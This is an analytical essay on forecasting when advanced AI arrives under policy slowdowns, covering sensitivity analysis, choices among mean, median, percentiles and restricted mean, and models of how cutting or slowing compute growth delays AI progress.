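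Adoption is seldom all or nothing. Governments may sign a treaty and enforce half of it, or pass a mild law instead, so "not adopted" can't always mean r = 1. Adoption may also depend on the baseline. Bayesian Investor expects increasingly impressive AI to push politicians into a serious debate about regulation in 2027. If fast progress makes a slowdown more likely, a forecaster should not use the same 30% with both fast and slow baselines. But a slow baseline gives governments more time to negotiate, so the direction of the correlation is unclear.

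### Which assumptions matter most

Each of these options adds inputs, and some will matter much more than others. One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis measures how far the result moves when one input changes from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their central values. The table below shows how far each input moves the pause-cost model's estimate of the immediate change in the S&P 500. The central estimate is a fall of 27.8%.

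| Input | Fall at the low value | Fall at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Growth of available compute | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (1 or 4 years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |

The length of the pause barely affects the stock market's first reaction, but it greatly affects the arrival year. In the running example, a fivefold slowdown delays arrival by 0.8 years if it lasts one year and by 3.2 years if it lasts four. A sensitivity analysis therefore applies only to the result it was run on, and one run on share prices or model counts can't be reused for timelines.

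Changing one input at a time also misses interactions. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, lowering the two most influential inputs separately reduces the predicted fall by 5.3 and 5.6 points, which add up to 10.9. Lowering both at once reduces it by only 8.9 points.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary together and estimates how much of the variance in the result comes from each. For an input X and a result Y,

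share of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

X's share of the variance depends on how much the result, averaged over all other inputs, changes as X changes. Suppose r_h and r_s are independent and both uniform between 0.2 and 1. Hardware policy then accounts for 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the variance in the speed of progress, and software policy for 31%. The shares add up to 100% here because the two contributions are additive. When inputs interact, some of the variance belongs to their combination, and when they are correlated, their shares overlap.

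Both methods depend on the input ranges. If the forecaster narrows the range for r_h to 0.6–1, the hardware share drops from 69% to 36%, although hardware contributes as much to progress as before. Similarly, in Epoch AI's one-at-a-time analysis, hardware efficiency and training time seemed unimportant mainly because Epoch was much less uncertain about them than about investment. A forecaster who gives policy the widest range in the model will tend to find that policy matters most. Variance is also a poor summary of arrival years with a long tail, since a few very late draws can dominate it. The chance of arrival by a fixed date is a better result to analyse.

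Break-even analysis avoids choosing a range. It starts from a delay and asks what factor would produce it. If the policy starts in year s and never ends,

break-even r = (T − s) / (T − s + delay)

For a ten-year delay in the running example, the answers are:

| Policy | What a ten-year delay requires |
|---|---|
| Slower progress from today | r = 0.29 |
| Slower progress from year 2 | r = 0.17 |
| Slower progress from year 3 | r = 0.09 |
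| Slower hardware growth, software unaffected | impossible, since the delay can't exceed 6 years |
| A complete pause, then normal speed | a pause of ten years |
| A single cut in effective compute | a cut to one ten-billionth |

Readers can then judge whether any government could do this. In a mixture, the break-even quantity is the probability of adoption, which must exceed 50% to move the median if the baseline date is fixed. Break-even analysis doesn't estimate how likely the required factor is, so it can expose an implausible claim but can't replace a forecast.

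### When forecasters replaced the inputs of a published model

A 2023 comparison shows how far a forecast date can move when several inputs change at once. Epoch AI had published an interactive version of its Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model samples values for investment, hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement, then calculates the share of simulations in which the available compute exceeds the requirement by each year.

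The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar replaced some of these inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

| | Epoch's inputs | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.2 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
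| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Counted from 2023, the wait grew from 13 years to 29 or 42, a slowdown factor of 2.2 or 3.2. None of these changes represented a policy. Participants gave reasons such as technology companies cutting costs and a shortage of training data. Their forecasts closed in October 2022, before some of the research that Epoch used. The comparison shows how sensitive the model is to growth rates, but it isn't evidence that regulation would delay AI by 16 or 29 years.

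It does not capture the participants' full views either. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly, the answer was 3.75%. Epoch AI has since revised its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress, along with other parts of the model, and now gives a median of 2029 with a 10–90% range of 2025 to 2084. With a baseline that wide, adding a policy factor may change the forecast less than the choice of baseline inputs does.

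### Does a wide range inform or mislead?

The objection to wide ranges is that they turn a lack of knowledge into precise-looking probabilities of very late dates. For example, a forecast with r uniform between 0.05 and 1 gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives after year 27.6. That date follows from the forecaster's choice of 0.05 as the lower limit, but readers may take it for a finding about AI. With a lower limit of 0.2, the forecast would give a 10% chance of arrival after year 14.3.

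Defenders of wide ranges can reply that stopping at 0.2 also assumes something, namely that no policy could slow progress more than fivefold. An enforced pause would slow it more than that for as long as it lasted. Readers can't see this assumption in the output of a narrow range, which doesn't show the futures the forecaster left out. There is good reason to worry about hidden assumptions, since Sarma and colleagues call compute-based models extremely sensitive to their parameters and note that modest changes to one group of inputs can move the dates in Ajeya Cotra's model by decades.

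The reply seems right about narrow ranges, but it doesn't justify presenting the tail of a wide range as if it came from evidence. A forecaster can include very low factors and publish the dates under two or three lower bounds, so readers can see which numbers depend on the choice of bound. In the example, lowering the bound from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the chance of arrival before year 5 from 25% to 21%, but nearly doubles the 90th percentile.

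Outside constraints can also narrow a range. Epoch calculated how much electricity its draft scenarios of model counts would need in 2030 and judged it too high, so it cut the assumed cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median case and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The low end of a policy range deserves a similar check. Before including a factor of 0.05, a forecaster can work out how many chips and laboratories a regulator would have to control, in which countries and for how long.

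## Should the forecast report a mean year, a median year or something else?

A wider range of policy effects mostly adds late dates to a forecast, and whether readers notice depends on which number the forecaster reports. Allowing for a drastic policy can leave the median year almost unchanged, but a single guess about how long the slowdown would last can move the mean year by a decade. Neither number summarizes a forecast with a long tail well, though each is the right one for some questions.

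### What the two numbers answer

The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. It minimises the expected squared error, which treats a ten-year miss as a hundred times as bad as a one-year miss. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. It minimises the expected absolute error, which is the average number of years by which the guess misses.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the milestone arrives in year 4 and a 20% chance that a slowdown delays it to year 20. The median is year 4 and the mean is year 7.2.

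| Year reported | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 51.2 |
| 7.2 | 5.1 | 41.0 |

Which guess is better depends on how errors are counted. Year 7.2 is also a date when the milestone cannot arrive in this forecast.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that comparing forecasts can mislead if nobody specifies whether to report a mean, a median or another summary. He simulated a volatile asset price and scored several forecasters on 100,000 daily predictions. One forecaster knew how the simulation generated prices and reported the true mean each day. Another always predicted 0.05 and had a lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. A forecaster who had the same knowledge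 as the first but reported the median scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either name the summary they want or say in advance how they will score it.

Arrival years for AI are skewed in the same direction, and people seldom say which summary statistic they are using. One reader of *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a LessWrong post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), commented that they think of the mode, the single most likely date. The reader noted that this tends to make timelines look shorter.

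### How a median can miss a drastic policy

The first example used fixed dates. In a more realistic version, both waits are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median wait is 4 years without a policy and 20 years with a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is still 20%. A log standard deviation of 0.5 puts about two thirds of the no-policy cases between years 2.4 and 6.6.

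The overall median is the year x for which

0.8 × P(no-policy wait ≤ x) + 0.2 × P(slowdown wait ≤ x) = 0.5

Hardly any slowdown cases arrive in the first few years, so the second term is almost zero. The median is therefore the point by which 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the no-policy cases have arrived, which is year 4.7. The mean of a lognormal wait with this spread is 1.133 times its median, so

overall mean = 1.133 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = 8.2 years

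If the slowdown makes the median wait 40 years instead of 20, the overall median is still 4.7 years and the mean rises to 12.7. The median depends on how likely the slowdown is, but hardly at all on how long it lasts. This changes once a slowdown becomes more likely than not:

| Chance of a slowdown | Median (20-year slowdown wait) | Median (40-year) | Mean (20-year) | Mean (40-year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
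| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 29.0 |

The median year is robust when the probability of a treaty is below about 40%, but between 40% and 60% it is less stable than the mean. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether a treaty is slightly more or slightly less likely than not could publish medians many years apart.

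### How the tail drives the mean

The mean reflects both the chance of a slowdown and its length, which seems to make it the better number for policy. But a guess that nobody can support moves it as much as a well-supported estimate does. Doubling the slowdown wait from 20 years to 40 raises the mean from 8.2 to 12.7, and so would raising the chance of a 20-year slowdown from 20% to 45%. A reader who sees only the mean can't tell whether it rose because the forecaster learned something about politics or because they picked a larger number for the worst case.

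The same problem arises when the forecaster draws a rate factor from a range. If r is uniform between a and 1 and the milestone arrives in year 4/r,

mean arrival = 4 × ln(1/a) / (1 − a)

With a lower limit of 0.2, the mean is 8.0 years and the median is 6.7. With a lower limit of 0.05, the mean is 12.6 years and the median is 7.6. A lower limit of 0.01 gives a mean of 18.6 years. As the limit approaches zero, the logarithm grows without bound and so does the mean, but the median only rises to 8 years and the milestone is still certain to arrive eventually. Putting the average value of r into 4/r gives the median here, so a forecaster who reports that result as the mean will give too early a date.

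A Monte Carlo analysis can hide this, because the average wait across 10,000 draws is always a finite number. The smallest draw will typically be around 0.0001, which implies a wait of 40,000 years and adds 4 years to the average by itself. Running the simulation again will give a different mean, and using more draws will tend to make it larger.

Surveys have produced even stranger means. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. This mean is taken over people rather than over one forecaster's possible futures, but it is so large for the same reason, which is that a wait can't be shorter than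 zero but has no upper limit.

The Huber mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) defines it as the number that minimises Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses this loss to compare forecasts of temperature and wind. In the two-date example, if errors of 10 years or more count as large, the Huber mean is year 6.5, and it stays there if the slowdown date moves from year 20 to year 40. It therefore reflects the chance of a policy without moving later as the tail gets longer. But the result depends on the 10-year threshold, and few readers would know what "year 6.5" meant, so the Huber mean is probably of little use in a public forecast.

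### The problem of "never"

All the forecasts so far assume that the milestone eventually arrives. If there is any chance that it never does, the mean year is unusable. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* gives an indefinite ban and an earlier catastrophe as reasons it might never arrive. The mean is infinite if a modeller treats "never" as an infinite wait, and undefined if the modeller leaves the wait undefined. For example, if a forecaster adds a 1% chance of a permanent ban to a baseline with a median of 4 years, the mean becomes infinite, while the median moves by nine days.

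The usual solution is to report the year given that the milestone arrives. For a policy forecast this can be badly misleading, because it excludes the futures in which the policy had the most effect. If the 20% branch in the mixture is a permanent ban, the mean year given arrival is 4.5, the same as with no policy. If the branch is only a 20-year slowdown, the mean is 8.2, so the weaker policy appears to delay AI more than the ban does.

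The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a conditional year of this kind. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that this agreement happens, the panel gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

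"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore not quite what the survey found. Multiplying by the 80% gives

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall median falls between 2050 and 2065, or around 2058 if the probability rises evenly between those dates. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, and it may match no individual expert's view. The mean can't be calculated because the other 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival. A treaty that pushed many of the later arrivals past 2100 would lower the 80% probability of arrival by 2100, but it would also make the conditional median, which counts only arrivals by that date, earlier. Anyone who quoted only the median year would then report that AI was expected sooner.

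*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests stating the chance of "never" next to the year if that chance isn't negligible. A forecaster should do at least this when the policy under discussion is a ban.

### Alternatives to a single year

The table compares other summaries of the mixture with the mean and median. The last three columns all give the policy a 20% chance.

| Summary | No policy | 20-year slowdown | 40-year slowdown | Permanent ban |
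|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 8.2 | 12.7 | infinite or undefined |
| 10th percentile | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90th percentile | 7.6 | 20 | 40 | never |
| Arrival within 5 years | 67% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 97% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Arrival within 20 years | over 99% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Restricted mean, 20-year horizon | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

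The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles show how wide a forecast is without requiring an average of the tail. Doubling the slowdown wait doubles the 90th percentile, and the reader can see that the other two change little. Percentiles can also handle a permanent ban, since "never" is a valid 90th percentile. But like the median, they can fail to show a policy's effect. If the chance of a slowdown were 5% instead of 20%, the 90th percentile would be about year 9 whether the slowdown wait was 20 years or 40.

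Percentiles suit people who have to be ready by some date. If each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early, the plan with the lowest expected loss is to be ready by the 10th percentile. That is year 2.3 in the mixture, and it hardly depends on the length of the slowdown. If being early is worse than being late, people should aim for a later percentile.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that single dates are inadequate for planning and that people should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many are themselves very unsure. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only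 a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10–90% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean 3 to 5.

One reader accepted the broad distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because work aimed at them has more leverage. This is a fair objection to planning by probability alone, but it isn't a reason to report a single date. Another reader worried that friends without statistical training would not understand a distribution. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040, which expresses two percentiles in plain English.

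### Probabilities by fixed dates

Some decisions depend only on whether transformative AI arrives before a particular date. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He doesn't need a mean or a median for this calculation, and the result is the same whether the remaining 80% of the probability lies in the 2030s or the 2090s.

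In the mixture, a 20% chance of a slowdown lowers the probability of arrival within five years from 67% to 54%. A reader could easily overlook this 13-point effect if shown only the median, which moves by 0.7 years. Giving the probability of arrival by a fixed date also lets a forecaster avoid describing the far tail. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead lowered his model's probability of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which he could do without saying when the other 20% would arrive. But readers can infer little about the rest of the curve from one date. The 20-year slowdown, the 40-year slowdown and the permanent ban all give 54% at five years, so a forecaster should also publish the probability for at least one late date.

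When the probabilities come from people instead of a model, the wording of the question also matters. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, some researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 20 years. Others estimated the probability for a given number of years, and their median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The two formats should have produced the same curve but did not, so forecasters who compare a survey with and without a policy should use the same format in both.

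### Separate results for each policy branch

A forecaster can also report the branches separately, along with the chance of a slowdown. In the example, that chance is 20%. Without a slowdown, the median is year 4 and the 10–90% range is 2.1 to 7.6; with one, the median is year 20 and the range is 10.5 to 38. A reader who thinks the chance of a slowdown is 50% can recombine the branches and get a median of year 8.9.

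Separate branches with and without the policy are the best format for a government deciding whether to adopt it, since the government's decision determines which branch applies. This format is also the easiest to criticise, because it keeps technical and political guesses separate. The AI Futures Project publishes only the branch in which progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is enough for studying the technology, but someone planning a career or a budget also needs the other branch and its probability.

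### The restricted mean

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times such as the time until a patient dies, has a version of the mean that stays finite. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the average wait up to a chosen horizon h, with any longer wait counted as h:

restricted mean = E[min(T, h)]

T is the waiting time. The restricted mean is the area under the curve of the probability that the milestone has not yet arrived, from today to the horizon. The difference between two scenarios' restricted means is the area between their curves.

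For example, if the milestone arrives in year 4 without a policy and in year 8 with one, the no-policy curve drops from 1 to 0 in year 4 and the policy curve does so in year 8. The area between them is 4 years, the same as the delay. With a 6-year horizon, the wait under the policy counts as 6 years, so the difference is 2 years.

In the mixture, with a 20-year horizon, the restricted mean is 4.5 years in the no-policy branch and 17.0 years in the slowdown branch. A 20% chance of the slowdown adds a fifth of the 12.5-year difference, or 2.5 years, which gives the 7.0 in the table. Doubling the slowdown wait raises the result only to 7.6, and a permanent ban also gives 7.6 after rounding.

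The restricted mean suits costs that build up each year until the milestone arrives. A funder who pays $1 million a year for safety work until then, for at most 20 years, should expect to pay $7.0 million in total under the 20-year slowdown. Without the limit, the expected cost would depend on the ordinary mean, and the funder would have to account for the chance that the milestone arrives much later.

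It is also a good way to compare policies whose effects change over time. Royston and Parmar recommend it for medical trials in which a single ratio between the risks in two groups would mislead, for example when surgery causes more deaths at first and fewer later. A pause that expires has a similarly uneven effect. However, *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* points out that the difference can change sign if the curves cross. The areas between the curves can then cancel, so a policy that prevents early arrivals and later speeds up progress could show almost no effect overall. The probabilities by fixed dates would show both changes.

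The choice of horizon is a judgement, and the forecaster has to state it. With a horizon of 50 years instead of 20, the 20-year slowdown gives a restricted mean of 8.1 years, the 40-year slowdown 11.2 and the permanent ban 13.6. A long horizon restores much of the mean's dependence on the tail, while a short one gives nearly the same value for a very long delay and a permanent ban. The forecaster should set the horizon to suit the decision, for example by using the length of a budget or a treaty, and should do so before seeing which horizon makes the policy look most effective.

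## How much does a cut in compute slow AI progress?

The slowdown factors in the earlier examples were assumptions. Two analyses try to estimate such factors from how AI companies use compute. A 2026 forum analysis built on the AI Futures Model estimates that cutting a company's research compute to a tenth slows progress by a factor of about 6. Whitfill and colleagues use a proportional rule, under which halving the growth of compute halves the speed of progress. The first result applies to a sudden cut after which compute stays low, and the second to compute that keeps growing, but more slowly. Both depend on how much software progress relies on compute, which nobody has measured well.

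### A tenfold cut in research compute

The forum analysis simulates an AI company that has to cut its research compute by a factor of 10, with the same proportional cut to experiments, automated researchers and the training of its best models. The result applies mainly to takeoff, the period between the full automation of coding and superintelligence. In the median simulation, takeoff lasts about 6 times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median factor is about 5.

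Most models of this kind calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. This works reasonably well while compute grows smoothly, but gives poor answers for a sudden cut. A modeller could represent the cut by dividing the accumulated total by 10, but the company's best AI would then become far less capable overnight in the forecast. The company would actually keep its trained AIs and could go on improving them and using them for research, so this method overstates the slowdown.

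The modeller could instead keep the accumulated total and let it grow at a tenth of the old speed. Each new algorithm then multiplies the value of all past training, even training done years before the algorithm was discovered, and progress slows by only about half, or less. This understates the slowdown, because a company needs compute to build a new algorithm into a model, and it now has a tenth as much.

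The forum analysis avoids both errors by counting training as a flow:

effective compute added a year = T × S

T is the number of operations the company uses for training each year, and S is software efficiency. A better algorithm makes all later training more effective but doesn't improve earlier training.

Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute. Its yearly training budget would add another 100 at today's software efficiency, and software efficiency doubles during the year. The company ends the year with about 244 units without a cut, or 114 with a tenth of the budget. Dividing the accumulated total by 10 would leave it with 10 units on the first day. Preserving the total would give it 220 by the end of the year.

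### Where the factor of 6 comes from

If E is effective compute, its growth rate is g = T × S / E. Cutting T to a tenth therefore cuts the speed of progress to a tenth at once. Some of the speed then returns, because

change in g = g × (growth rate of T × S − g)

Progress speeds up as long as T × S grows faster than E, so the slowdown is most severe just after the cut. For example, suppose software efficiency and effective compute were both growing by 1 order of magnitude a year, and the cut reduces software growth to 0.25. Growth in effective compute falls to 0.1, then recovers to 0.14 after one year, 0.17 after two and 0.22 after four.

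How far progress recovers depends on software. Under the AI Futures Model's rule, given earlier, software efficiency S grows at the rate R / S^β, where R is research effort and a higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. The cut divides compute by k, here 10, and research effort by k^ξ, where ξ is the elasticity of research effort to compute. If ξ is 1, research effort also falls tenfold, but if ξ is 0.5, it falls only 3.2-fold.

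The slowdown factor N comes from comparing a company that had its compute cut with one that didn't, when each reaches the same level of capability.

1. Both companies have the same E, but the restricted one has T/k. If it progresses N times more slowly, its software must be k/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has less training compute, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability.
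2. The software rule gives a second expression for the slowdown, N = k^ξ × (k/N)^β. The first term is the loss of research effort. The second is the added difficulty of improving software that is already more advanced.
3. Collecting the Ns gives N^(1+β) = k^(ξ+β), and therefore

N = k^((ξ+β)/(1+β))

With k = 10, ξ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78, and N is 6.0. Research effort falls 4.0-fold. The restricted company's software is 1.67 times as efficient at each level of capability, and the added difficulty slows the company by a further factor of 1.5, which gives the same total (4.0 × 1.5 = 6.0).

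The extremes make sense too. If β is close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find and only the lost research effort matters, so N is 10^0.6, or 4. If β is very large, better software can hardly make up for missing compute and N approaches the full 10. Other values give the following slowdown factors for a tenfold cut:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
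| ξ = 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

These values of ξ and β are illustrative. When the analysts ran the full simulation at their median settings, N was between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI was at the time of the cut. The formula therefore seems to be a fair summary of the model, though this doesn't show that the model is right.

The weakest input is ξ, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. One forecaster summarised the answers as a 2.5-fold gain in research effort from ten times the experiment compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.4. But the researchers had to imagine a change that few of them have seen, and the forecasters describe many of their model's parameters as intuitive guesses. There is a good argument for a higher value during takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that once AI systems do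 the coding, more coding labour helps less and less, and the supply of compute for experiments limits research.

A simpler model gives a smaller effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so a tenfold cut slows progress 3.2-fold. In that model, compute affects the pace only through research effort. The forum analysis also includes the effect of a smaller training budget, and its formula gives 5.3 with the same elasticity of 0.5 and β = 0.8. Most of the gap between 3.2 and 6 therefore comes from the models' structure rather than the elasticity.

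The sixfold estimate could be too low because it treats training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, which would take much longer on a tenth of the compute. The estimate could also be too high, because researchers who are short of compute would look for ways to need less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several, including better extrapolation from small experiments and approaches that rely less on compute. The AI Futures Model leaves out such a shift.

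### What the factor of 6 is compared with

The forum analysis compares the restricted company with one whose compute and labour stop growing when it reaches the first milestone. The restricted company loses nine tenths of its compute at that point, and its compute and labour then stay fixed too. The factor of 6 therefore measures the effect of the cut on top of a freeze. In an ordinary baseline, compute keeps growing, so the gap between baseline and policy would be larger.

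One of the project's forecasters has estimated the effect of a freeze alone, in which training and experiment compute stop growing. With one set of parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 without a freeze. A freeze at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039, which makes the remaining wait 4 times as long. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays it to March 2031, about 2.2 years after the freeze begins instead of 1.2. The later freeze also lengthens takeoff from 1.33 years to 4.

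A late freeze has less effect because the company keeps the compute it already has and misses only what it would have gained later, a loss that takes years to build up. The forecaster estimated that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from growing experiment compute. Without that growth, software progress would gradually fall towards 30% of its normal speed, but would average about half of normal over the first 12 years. Since the freeze also ends the growth of training compute, which supplies roughly half of all progress, overall progress would average about a quarter of its normal speed over those years.

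The factor of 6 therefore applies to a duration calculated with frozen inputs. If takeoff would last 1.33 years with growing compute and 3 years (an invented figure) with frozen compute, a tenfold cut would make it last 18 years (3 × 6), not 8 (1.33 × 6). Anyone who multiplies a baseline with growing compute by 6 implicitly assumes that this growth hardly matters during takeoff.

### Slower growth in compute

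Whitfill and colleagues ask how a gradual slowdown in compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI agents. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and the compute that companies used for research and training each grew at a constant rate.

Their model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%,

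growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

Software efficiency follows the same kind of rule as in the AI Futures Model, except that compute for experiments is the only input to research. For software to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow as fast as ideas get harder to find, so

growth of software efficiency = (ξ/β) × growth of experiment compute

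If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + ξ/β) × growth of research compute

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth because the terms that multiply compute growth are constant. Software takes time to adjust, but Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent growth rates half of the adjustment happens within months.

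In this model, a temporary cut has a very different effect from a lasting one. If a company loses nine tenths of its research compute and the remainder then grows fivefold a year, compute is back at its old level after 1.4 years. Software catches up with compute, so the whole path ends up 1.4 years behind the baseline. A 90% cut in research compute can therefore mean a delay of 1.4 years or a sixfold slowdown, depending on whether the policy allows compute to grow again.

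Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI. They combined OpenAI's past spending on compute with the company's projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then stay at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute growth continues at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. AI agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it 7 years later than in a simple extrapolation. Limited investment causes this slowdown, but a law that produced the same compute path would have the same effect in the model.

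The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the wait falls after the slowdown begins. So the 7-year delay applies only to one milestone and one spending plan, and a forecaster can't add it to other dates.

### How well the evidence supports proportionality

The model implies that for a fixed set of algorithms, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share almost the same training methods. The researchers inferred the horizon from benchmark scores for most of the models. They measured it for Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

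A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because the larger Llama models were trained on the same amount of data as the smaller ones and so used their compute less efficiently. After an adjustment for this, the slope explained 95% of the variation.

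The fit is good, but the test covers the less disputed half of the model. It shows how the horizon changes when a company trains a larger model with the same algorithms. It can't show whether companies would find new algorithms more slowly with less compute, and the claim that halving compute growth halves progress depends on that. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. A curve that bends downwards fits the data slightly better and lengthens the delays, from 2 years to 7 for the one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

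They also checked the effect of counting human researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This check doesn't count AI systems as researchers. The main model rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of compute. Its forecast therefore applies only until such an explosion begins, if one ever does. Many people who favour a slowdown do so mainly because such an explosion might happen.

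METR's 2026 measurements are somewhat hard to reconcile with the model. Whitfill and colleagues used a horizon doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports doubling times from METR's updated set of tasks of 196 days for the same period, but only 131 days since 2023. Horizon growth therefore seems to have sped up by about half. If horizon growth is always proportional to growth in research compute, then compute growth must have sped up by the same proportion.

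Training compute has not obviously accelerated by that much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts its growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, close to the long-run trend. But training is only part of research compute, and spending on experiments may have grown faster. The other explanation is that something besides compute has been speeding up progress, perhaps better training methods or help from AI in research. If so, a slowdown in compute would reduce progress less than proportionally.

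If the rule is correct, faster progress also shortens the delay. Suppose a milestone is eight doublings away and compute growth halves after three years. With a doubling time of 7 months, the milestone would arrive after 4.7 years without the slowdown and 6.3 years with it. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would arrive after 2.9 years, before the slowdown begins.

### Capability and efficiency as separate targets

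Tadepalli, an economist's model of AI research in hand, asks which part of the process a government should try to slow.

He divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency includes doing a task better as well as doing it with less compute.

A software-only explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Each has a rate of return, and each return must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. For efficiency,

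return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

So each doubling of cumulative research input slightly more than doubles efficiency, which is just enough to sustain the next doubling.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's horizons and task lengths. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, he gets a return of 3.45. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and its return was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

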